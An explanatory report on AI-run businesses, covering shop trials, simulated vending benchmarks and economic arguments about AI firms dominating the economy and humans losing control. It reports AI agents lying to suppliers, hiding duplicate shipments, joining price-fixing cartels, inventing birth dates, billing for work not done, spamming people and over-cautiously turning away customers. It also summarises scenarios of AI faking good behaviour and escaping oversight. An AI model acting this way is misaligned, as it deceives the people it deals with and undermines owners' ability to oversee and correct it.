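# Will AI-run firms outcompete human-run firms and come to dominate the economy?

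## What an AI-run firm is and how well AI runs businesses today

An AI-run firm is a business in which AI systems make the main management decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge, whom to hire and how much to spend, regardless of who owns the business or does the physical work. In a human-run firm, people make those decisions, however much AI they use. Since 2025, a few companies have put AI systems in charge of small shops and websites to test how well they manage them.

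AI-run firms could come to dominate the economy only if AI were able to run a business and those firms outcompeted human-run ones. What people would lose as a result would depend on whether human owners kept control of the firms and whether the law still required people to head them.

### Work, management and ownership

A firm brings workers and assets under one management to make and sell something. It could buy most of what it needs from outsiders, one job at a time, but finding them, bargaining with them and enforcing the deals all cost money. These expenses, which economists call transaction costs, help determine what a firm does itself and what it buys.

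Keeping work inside the firm creates its own problem. A shop's manager may have different aims from the owner, and usually knows more about what happened in the shop that day. Economists call the owner the principal, the party someone else works for, and the manager the agent, the party who does the work. AI researchers use "agent" to mean an AI system that carries out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a bank card, so an AI shop manager is an agent in both senses.

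AI could take over a firm's work, its management or its ownership, in any order. A firm is AI-run if AI manages it, even if humans do the work. An insurer that replaces all its claims handlers and programmers with AI is still human-run if its executives set the strategy and the budget. A shop where people do nearly all the visible work is AI-run if an AI system picks the stock and schedules the staff, even if a human owner can close it at any time. In an ownerless firm, AI is the manager and no human owner can claim the profits or replace the management. Every business in the trials below had an owner who could shut it down, so the trials provide evidence about management but almost none about ownership.

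"Dominate" is ambiguous too. It can mean that AI-run firms produce most of the economy's output, that AI systems make most of its decisions, or that AI systems control most of its wealth. If pension funds owned every AI-run firm, AI could produce most of the output and make most of the decisions while the wealth still belonged to pensioners. But a few ownerless firms that never paid a dividend could accumulate wealth far out of proportion to their sales.

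### A shop in an office

In early 2025 Anthropic let one of its AI models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude chose the stock, set the prices, e-mailed the wholesaler and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff, over the office chat system. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems behave when they run things, restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler.

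The shop lost money, and the agent running it made obvious mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent only noted the request. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, at a loss. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 percent discount, though they were nearly all of its customers. It then announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of the failures.

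Anthropic's report on the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), partly confirms that. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 ran the business, with software for tracking customers, a record of what each item had cost, and a better web browser. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business opened in New York and London. Anthropic also installed a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but this did little good. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and so had much the same blind spots. Requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price worked better.

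It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from a better manager, because the model, the tools and the instructions all changed, and customers had begun to tire of pestering the shop for deals. The agent also could not pay for anything without going through a human. Staff had to step in when it was about to sign a contract for future delivery of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids, and again when it offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An agent that copes with honest customers can still lose its owner a lot of money if dishonest ones find it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that when the Wall Street Journal's reporters got their own machine, they talked it into giving away its entire stock.

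### A simulated year

Tests in real office shops are slow and every shop is different, so Andon Labs also tests models in simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs a vending machine for one simulated year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, pays $2 a day for its location and handles refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and sales vary with price, season and weather. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete for customers.

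Scores have risen fast. xAI's Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the latest results, from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. GPT-6 Sol also won three of four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the simulation, the OpenAI models earned many times the fees for using them, which came to $104 for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra.

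Some of that money came from lying. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, all three of the new models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the lower prices. In another run, after one supplier refused it a discount, it presented the discounted price as that supplier's actual price, and a competitor matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

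This makes the scores harder to interpret as a measure of business skill. A real wholesaler who catches a customer inventing quotes can stop supplying it or tell others in the trade, but the score excludes any resulting losses after day 365. Still, deception does not seem necessary for a good result. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, never lied in Andon Labs' tests. Conduct can also change quickly from one version to the next. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

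### Shops with human staff

Andon Labs moved from vending machines to a real shop in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock of books, candles and games, set the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted, soon after the opening, a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In August the shop, Andon Market, had still made no profit, and a press report on a visit in September described it in the headline as having no customers and losing money fast.

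The staff do not legally depend on Luna for their jobs, because Andon Labs itself employs the two full-time workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection (Fortune, 2026). In August the shop dismissed someone for the first time, a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes conversation logs showing that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but took no action under the contract. People at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, although headlines said that an AI had fired a human. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human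 boss would probably have acted much sooner.

So humans helped make the hardest management decision in the shop's short history. The weakness behind it was that the agent lost track of something it had decided months before, which a 77-hour trial or a single long task would never reveal.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in spring 2026, run by an AI agent called Mona. Mona handled hiring well. It posted the job listings, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. But it made mistakes when ordering supplies. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and, when told about the problem, suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's own account, which says the baristas put the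 strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Any barista could easily have prevented these errors, and an AI manager that asked its staff before ordering would avoid most of them.

### Businesses bought as going concerns

In November 2026, the San Francisco startup Skyfall AI launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small online businesses Skyfall had bought. Skyfall markets Steve as the world's first AI chief executive. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports early results supplied by the company. Monthly revenue at one business had risen by 127.7 percent, revenue at the second was still 3 percent below its level at the time of purchase, and the third business was too new to judge.

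The 127.7 percent rise in revenue is the best result from any of these trials, but it is weak evidence. A business can more than double its revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. Very small businesses also double or halve their revenue for many reasons. With one success, one slight decline and one unknown result, it is too early to credit the management.

A human owner sets the direction for Steve-001's three businesses and approves the most important decisions. The businesses are AI-run firms if this approval is a formality, but closer to human-run firms with very capable software if the owner often says no. Nothing published about Steve-001 shows which is the case. The agents do reorganise themselves to some degree. After two of them got stuck handing the same website update back and forth, the system changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent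 to settle such disputes.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench, or MMM-Bench, removed most of the human help and even let the AI choose the business. Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, start five real businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a payment system, web hosting, a browser and e-mail, and that the models could create further AI agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product or service that customers could not get by simply asking a chatbot.

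All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Their listed losses add up to $2,742, and together they made 12 sales worth $826.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

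Andon Labs ranks the models by average profit, so Astra came first without selling anything. Its advertising cost an average of just $65 for each business. It would not agree to websites' terms of service for the businesses, asked humans for help 21 times, and read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Andon Labs says Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports Andon Labs' remark that this calculation was based more on pessimism than on data. The calculation was still correct, because $1,000 left in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. An earlier version of Astra leads the simulated vending benchmark by a clear margin, but that success did not carry over to finding a real customer.

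Claude Fable 5.2's businesses are better evidence of how far AI-run businesses are from making a profit. Two of them sold to people with an urgent need and money to spend. Rescheck Desk sold four reports that builders need for energy-code permits, for $316 in total. Same Day Funeral Programs took in $338 from two orders but still lost $503, which implies that it spent about $840, most of its capital, to get them. Fable's other five sales brought in $44 in total.

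Finding buyers cost too much. With unsolicited messages banned, all 12 sales came through Google's paid advertisements, and only 1.7 percent of the clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase. Faisal puts the typical rate for human-run sites at about 4 percent. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,710. At a 4 percent rate, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, which would still have meant a small loss even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill. This estimate is rough because it rests on 11 sales, but it fits Andon Labs' conclusion that frontier models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

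The models also differed in what they would do to keep a business running. Neon was the most independent and completed tasks that the other two passed to a human. But it also twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. No model in the trial combined Neon's initiative with Fable's honesty, though an owner would want both.

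Another group got worse results with fewer rules. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer, 72 hours and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They made no revenue. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' e-mail addresses and spammed them, and most of the agents were idle most of the time. The group's earlier *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a trial that gave one model an existing phone app with 61 users. A day later the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the bank balance had fallen by about $100. The ban on unsolicited messages in MMM-Bench therefore probably prevented few honest sales.

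Bottleneck Labs also counted the cost of running the models, which the MMM-Bench totals leave out. Its seven agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent only $360 on everything else. At the same rate of about $400 per agent, computing for the 15 businesses in MMM-Bench would have cost about $6,000, more than twice the reported loss. The true figure could be much higher or lower because the models and their workloads differ.

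### No human manager to compare with

None of the real-world trials put a human manager in the same position with the same money, which is the most serious gap in the evidence about competition. Few people could think up a business, build it and turn a profit on $1,000 within 77 hours either, so 15 losses are weak evidence that AI manages worse than people do. The 4 percent purchase rate is a general figure for human-run sites, many of which have presumably had more than three days to find customers, and Petersson's remark about the late worker is one founder's guess. Skyfall compared people and AI directly in late 2025, in a simulated amusement park, and Stanciuc reports that the human players did several times better than the leading AI agents. But that result comes from a game, and the agents predated those in MMM-Bench by a year.

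The experiments are also small. A vending machine, a gift shop and a few websites do not test whether AI can manage a thousand people or keep a supplier's trust for ten years. They are also too small to benefit from the claimed advantages of AI-run firms, such as copying a good manager at almost no cost. Publicity makes the results harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff bought tungsten cubes partly for the fun of outwitting the AI shopkeeper, and a shop known across San Francisco for its AI manager probably gets visitors, at least at first, that another seller of candles and paperbacks would not.

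The companies reporting these results, Andon Labs and Skyfall, also build the systems they describe. Andon Labs has published repeated losses from its own shops and benchmarks. It would not invent those to promote its platform for autonomous businesses, but because it also tests AI for safety, it has some reason to pick out alarming episodes. Skyfall announced its 127.7 percent on the day it launched the product, and outsiders would need the accounts of all three businesses, including costs, to assess the figure.

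## Whether AI-run firms would win in competition

Most AI managers of real businesses have lost money so far, so the case that AI-run firms will beat human-run ones depends on AI getting better. It has four steps:

1. AI will do every job in a firm, management included, at lower cost than people.
2. Because AI is digital, an AI-run firm can do things that no human organisation can, such as copying its best manager.
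3. Human-run firms cannot get the same gains by buying AI.
4. So competition will favour AI-run firms until they dominate.

The claim about buying AI is the most doubtful. If human-run firms could buy everything that makes AI-run firms cheap and fast, better AI would help both kinds of firm and give neither a competitive advantage.

### An economy of copied workers

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out in detail what would happen if employers could copy their workers. The workers are emulations, or ems, hypothetical computer copies of particular human brains that can do the same work as the originals. An employer trains one em for a job and then makes as many copies as needed.

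Copying drives down wages. Good lawyers earn a lot today partly because they are scarce. If an em lawyer earned ten times what its computer cost to run, someone would profit by running another copy, and copies would keep entering the market until the wage was close to the cost of the hardware. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Firms would then hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost more, Hanson adds in passages quoted in economist Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib. The argument depends on enough ems agreeing to copy themselves, and on ems not organising to keep wages up.

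Ems could also work much faster than people. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, so a fast em would cost more per hour but about the same per piece of work. In an interview with MIT IDE, a digital economy research group, he gave 1,000 times human speed as typical. At that speed, an em manager would do 40 hours of thinking in about two and a half minutes. He expects fast managers to oversee more subordinates, em firms to be larger and better run than today's firms, and the world economy to double every few weeks.

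People would lose the competition for jobs in this economy, including management jobs, and could not earn wages. They would live like retirees on what they already owned. They would still own a lot of capital, and their total wealth would rise quickly even as their share of the world's wealth fell. Hanson told Gizmodo that most people would need assets such as stocks, bonds, real estate or patents to survive.

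In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan complains that Hanson's book gives only about 2 percent of its space to biological humans. He also expects ems (emulated human brains) to differ little from other advanced AI, because people would pick robot-like humans to emulate. Hanson thought other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That now looks wrong, because language models already run shops and nobody has emulated a human brain. But the wage argument only needs capable workers that are cheap to copy, whether or not they are emulations of people.

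### Copy, merge, scale, distil, evolve

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar reasoning to descendants of today's language models in his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. Patel assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how firms made of such AI would work.

The first advantage of an AI-run firm is that it could copy its workers. Once it has one AI as good as its best engineer, it pays only for the computing power to run another. It could copy managers and whole teams the same way. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, all working to the same plan. An AI-run firm could also merge what the copies learn, so a central AI could absorb every customer conversation and engineering decision, instead of the filtered reports a human chief executive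 sees.

An AI-run firm could also use more computing power for more valuable decisions, and Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. For narrower jobs, the firm could distil its large model into smaller, specialised ones. Finally, AI-run firms could evolve. Citing the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that excellent companies do not take over every market because they are made of people and cannot reproduce themselves. An AI-run firm could copy a successful division, change it slightly, and keep whichever version made more money.

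Developers routinely copy and distil models. Merging what the copies have learned into one central AI is much more speculative, at least for managers. The agent that runs Andon Labs' gift shop lost track of an attendance policy it had written, so a central AI that remembers everything its copies have learned is still some way off.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn that copies of one AI tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, so the mistakes do not average out. They compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that erased about $1 trillion in share value in 15 minutes. If a firm has 30,000 different middle managers, one of them has a fair chance of noticing a bad plan, but copies of a single manager might all miss it. Patel also expects that a firm and its staff would no longer have conflicting aims, because the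 copies would all work for the firm's profit. Hadfield and Koh agree that developers could try to design AI that doesn't shirk, but point out that nobody can yet be sure what goals an AI system is pursuing.

Patel developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Readers can reasonably take the essay as close to their view at the time, with the same low confidence.

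OpenAI's leaders have been bolder, though not consistently. A scale the company drew up in 2024 ends with AI that can function as a whole organisation. Cowen (2025), in *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, records Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in November 2025 that it would be shameful if another big company had an AI chief executive before OpenAI did. NDTV's *Why Sam Altman Wants AI To Take His Job* reports his guess that AI could run entire departments within "single-digit years". By July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, he was saying that people do not want an AI boss. The two claims could both be true, since AI might become able to run a company before anyone wants it to.

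Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put more weight on the limits to what intelligence can do. In an October 2024 essay, he asks what additional intelligence is worth once it is plentiful, and lists what would still hold it back, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, physical laws and constraints that people impose. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, builds on this essay.

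### Could human-run firms buy the same gains?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) offers a reason to think that AI-run firms could win. Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing range of systems that each perform some task for whoever asks. Earlier writers on advanced AI had usually imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. In Drexler's model, an agent that pursues goals is one product among many, and progress doesn't depend on it. Developing new AI is itself a set of tasks, so the services can also speed up the creation of more services. In a later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judges that the model fits the era of language models quite well.

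Drexler was writing about AI in general, but his idea also applies to firms. A family company that makes office chairs could buy design, market research, pricing and legal work from AI services as good as any an AI-run competitor uses. The family would still decide what chairs to make and how much to borrow. Developers already sell AI this way. The three models that ran the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' 77-hour trial were public products, so any human-run firm could have rented them too.

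But management is also a service that a firm can buy. If the family buys pricing advice from an AI and always follows it, the AI sets the prices. If the family does the same with products, hiring and budgets, the company has become an AI-run firm, even if it keeps the family's name. So a human-run firm can buy nearly everything an AI-run firm has, but it can't replace its managers with AI and remain human-run. Whether it can compete depends on what those managers add and how much they slow it down.

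Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom was OpenAI's chief economist when their chapter came out, describe a model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI that can carry out projects alone raises total output more than AI that can only help people with theirs. AI that can only help does more for less knowledgeable workers. In this model, a rule that people must finish every project would therefore lower total output, though the model cannot show how large the loss would be in an actual firm.

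Established firms are also handicapped because their work is organised around people. Chatterji and colleagues point out that reorganising it is expensive and takes skilled staff away from what currently earns money. A new firm can design its work around AI from the start. But large existing firms may have better access to computing power and closer relationships with AI developers. They also have years of internal data, which could give them an advantage once everyone can buy the same AI. Patel similarly argues that even if General Motors cloned an engineer as good as Tesla's, it would still lack Tesla's millions of hours of driving data.

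Equal access to AI also limits what an AI-run firm can earn. If a founder builds something with AI workers, a competitor with the same AI can probably build it too. This would change if a developer kept its best model for its own businesses. If only a few companies controlled the best AI, they could also charge so much for it that their customers, whether AI-run or human-run, made little profit.

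### What one slow step costs

Suppose a process takes people 100 hours. AI takes over 95 hours of that work and does it 100 times faster, while people still do the other five. The process now takes 5.95 hours, which is about 17 times faster than before. If AI took over the last five hours of work at the same rate, the process would take one hour, which is 100 times faster than before. Leaving 5 percent of the original work to people therefore makes the process take about six times as long as it would with AI alone.

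Firms would therefore be under pressure to remove people from decisions, and the pressure would grow as AI got faster. But they would not need to remove everyone. If people kept half an hour of the original 100 hours, the process would still run about 67 times faster. This calculation doesn't account for people checking some of the work while AI continued with the rest.

Keeping people in the process can be worth the delay. Suppose they add about five hours to each run and each hour costs the firm $1,000, for a total of about $5,000 a run. If they catch a $1 million mistake once in every 100 runs, they save an average of $10,000 a run, so the firm is better off keeping them. But if AI improves until it makes that mistake only once in 1,000 runs, they save an average of only $1,000 a run, and the firm does better without them.

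Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which the final decision should go to whoever has the highest chance of correcting an existing error relative to their chance of adding a new one. In 2025 they expected this to be a person in most cases, though not inevitably. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. The experiment covered one narrow task, but it shows that a human check can make a decision worse as well as slower.

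Physical work greatly reduces the AI-run firm's advantage. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 hours are spent on shipping and waiting for paint to dry, which AI cannot speed up. The process now takes 25.75 hours with five hours of human work and 20.8 hours without it. The AI-run firm is therefore about 24 percent faster, compared with nearly six times faster before. Human managers are a much smaller handicap in a firm that builds houses than in one that writes software.

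Economists call such slow steps weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the whole economy in this way, with total output Y depending on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even if all tasks but one had infinite output, total output would be no higher than the output of the remaining task.

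Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. That figure is very sensitive to σ. With two equal halves, the formula gives a 19 percent increase if σ is 0.2, but output doubles if σ is 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), replies that automation will come sooner than even their fastest scenario allows, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in that scenario. Coey, in *Why Economists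 and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

Competition between firms depends more on which firms have the weak link. A slow port delays AI-run and human-run firms alike. It limits how rich AI makes everyone and narrows the gap between the two kinds of firm, but a firm that is 24 percent faster can still take customers from the others. Human-run firms are safer if the weak link is something only people do well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) suggests that choosing the task may be such a link, since computers invert matrices at great speed but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Choosing what is worth doing is a large part of management, and AI still seems to be poor at it. In Andon Labs' trial, the models chose all 15 businesses themselves, and every one lost money.

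### Giant firms or busier markets

Patel expects AI-run firms to become much larger than today's companies. The reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because they avoid the transaction costs of using the market. If copies of one AI can coordinate with almost no effort, the firm should do far more work itself instead of buying it from others. Patel does not predict a single firm that runs everything, because a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which profits and losses provide.

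Hadfield and Koh also think AI could lead to very large firms. Large organisations are hard to run because people communicate slowly and mostly dislike work, but AI may not have these limitations. They describe a model in which the cost of combining different skills in one firm gradually falls, until the economy suddenly shifts from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

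But AI also makes it cheaper to buy from outside suppliers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps them, at very low cost. They expect big changes in what firms make and what they buy, but do not predict whether firms will grow or shrink.

In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict that firms will be smaller in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Linking each of 100 suppliers directly to every other takes 4,950 connections, but linking each to one shared standard takes only 100. With such a standard, a customer could state what they want, and specialised AI agents would compete to do each part. This works only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds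 infrastructure for this kind of market, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction. They concede that AI also makes coordination inside a firm cheaper, which on its own would favour larger firms.

Coase's theory doesn't settle whether AI will favor small specialists or giant firms until someone measures which falls faster, the cost of buying on the market or the cost of organizing work inside a firm. In a market full of small specialists, a family chair company can buy each ability separately and stay competitive. If giant firms do everything internally, they keep what their AI copies learn, and the family cannot buy it. Small firms would not guarantee human management, however, because many of the specialists could be AI-run. AI could produce most of the economy's output while people chose what to order.

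### How fast the balance could shift

A modest advantage would take decades to transform the economy. If AI-run firms produced 1 percent of output and grew 15 percent a year, while all other firms grew 3 percent, AI-run firms would reach half of output in about 42 years. If they grew 50 percent a year instead, it would take about 12 years.

How soon AI-run firms would dominate depends on how much faster they grow than human-run firms, not on how fast the whole economy grows. They could take customers from human-run firms even in an economy that grows 2 percent a year. But such a lead is hard to sustain. Growing 15 percent a year for 42 years means becoming about 350 times larger, and firms that grow quickly from a tiny base usually slow down long before that.

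The illustration also leaves out a faster way for AI-run firms to spread, which is for human-run firms to hand their main decisions to AI. These firms would keep their customers, data and factories. If a few AI-run firms were clearly more profitable, many others could convert within a few years, without having to go bankrupt first. How many converted would depend partly on whether owners, staff and customers would accept an AI boss, and Altman's change of mind suggests that many would not.

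## Whether human owners would keep control

If AI-run firms outcompete human-run firms, most of them will probably have human owners at first, because AI management can spread fastest through existing companies. Shareholders would still have a legal right to the profits and could replace management. But those rights help them only if they can tell when something is going wrong and can act on it.

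Owners can hand over decisions and still keep control, as the owners of large companies already do when they leave nearly every decision to managers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. By that standard, shareholders who never vote still have control if they could dismiss the AI chief executive. Even shareholders who vote every year may lack control if the reports they rely on are false.

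The three main arguments that people would lose control differ on the cause. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to pursue the wrong targets. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, expects competition between firms to push people out, even if each firm's AI does roughly what its owners ask. Jan Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to stop serving people once it no longer needs their work.

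### When profit stops measuring anything useful

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can try thousands of ways to raise a company's reported profit and keep the ones that work. It can't learn to improve customers' lives in the same way, because nobody can quickly measure whether each attempt worked.

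For a while, profit is a decent measure of how well a firm serves its customers. But if AI pursues profit hard enough, Christiano expects the easiest ways to raise it to be manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they tried to use the money to change something, their advisers would just convince them that they had succeeded. People would notice some of these problems and correct the targets the AI was given. Eventually the system would become too complex for people to correct, and they would need AI for that too, trained on another measurable target. Many people would be getting richer, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

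The second part of Christiano's argument concerns AI systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence would score well because good work would earn it more responsibility. Tests for good behaviour might only select the systems best at appearing to behave well. An automated company might one day abscond with the money. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many such systems might stop obeying at once, when people depended on them too much to recover. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default. He also sees a reason for hope, because training changes systems gradually and might settle on honest behaviour before any system is clever enough to fake it.

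In Andon Labs' vending simulation, AI models lied to suppliers, which fits the first part of this argument better than the second. The lies raised the bank balance that the models were scored on, and the money went to the business, so they are not evidence that an AI manager would cheat its owner.

### Do cleverer agents cost more?

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote about copied workers, answered Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). An owner who can't see everything a manager does may have to put up with an agency rent, which is whatever the manager gains beyond the pay it would have accepted. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so an owner who gets twice as much done loses about twice as much to the agent and still comes out ahead. He reads Christiano as predicting that the losses will grow so much faster than the gains that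 people end up far worse off, and he knows of no research on agents that supports this. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom, and he thinks it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupider ministers.

According to Hanson, the research finds that agents are harder to control when they can hide what they know and do, when nobody else could do their job, and when they coordinate easily with each other. AI managers with close competitors would be easy to replace, which would make them easier to control. But coordination might make them harder to control, because copies of the same AI share blind spots and might cover for each other.

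In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed principal-agent research and concluded that it provides little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts can enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action. Economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. The results also vary a lot with the details of the task, so there is no general estimate of how large AI's agency rents would be. Hanson replied that this complaint applies to any theory, and that anyone who thinks AI is a special case should build a model that shows it.

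Christiano told the reviewers that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, because ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems richer as a group and give humanity its first competitor for influence. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People could therefore gain from every AI manager they hired and still end up with a small share of the world's wealth.

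Hanson accepts that AI systems could save, accumulate capital and eventually control most of it, depending on how markets and property are set up. AI systems can accumulate rents this way only if they can keep them. To keep them, an AI manager that can't own anything would have to hide money or divert computing power, and an audit might catch it.

More recent work applies the theory directly to AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats the economics and law of agency as a sound basis for dealing with many of the risks. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) looks at systems in which one AI assigns tasks to others. The supervising AI faces the same problem as a human owner, because it doesn't see everything its subordinates see and they may have goals of their own. An owner who appoints one AI to supervise another would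 still have to know whether the supervisor is honest.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay on fully automated firms describes an AI chief executive that absorbs everything its copies learn. Patel worries that shareholders will know almost nothing by comparison. A human chief executive also knows more than the shareholders, but has only one person's time and memory, and has colleagues who might resign or talk to a journalist. Shareholders of an AI-run firm would need another source of information, such as auditors with their own AI and full access to the firm's records.

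### Firms that trade with each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a failure in which no single company or AI system is to blame. The failure begins with software that helps managers, but works so well that it ends up managing the staff itself. Companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing then start trading mainly with each other, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. They switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail.

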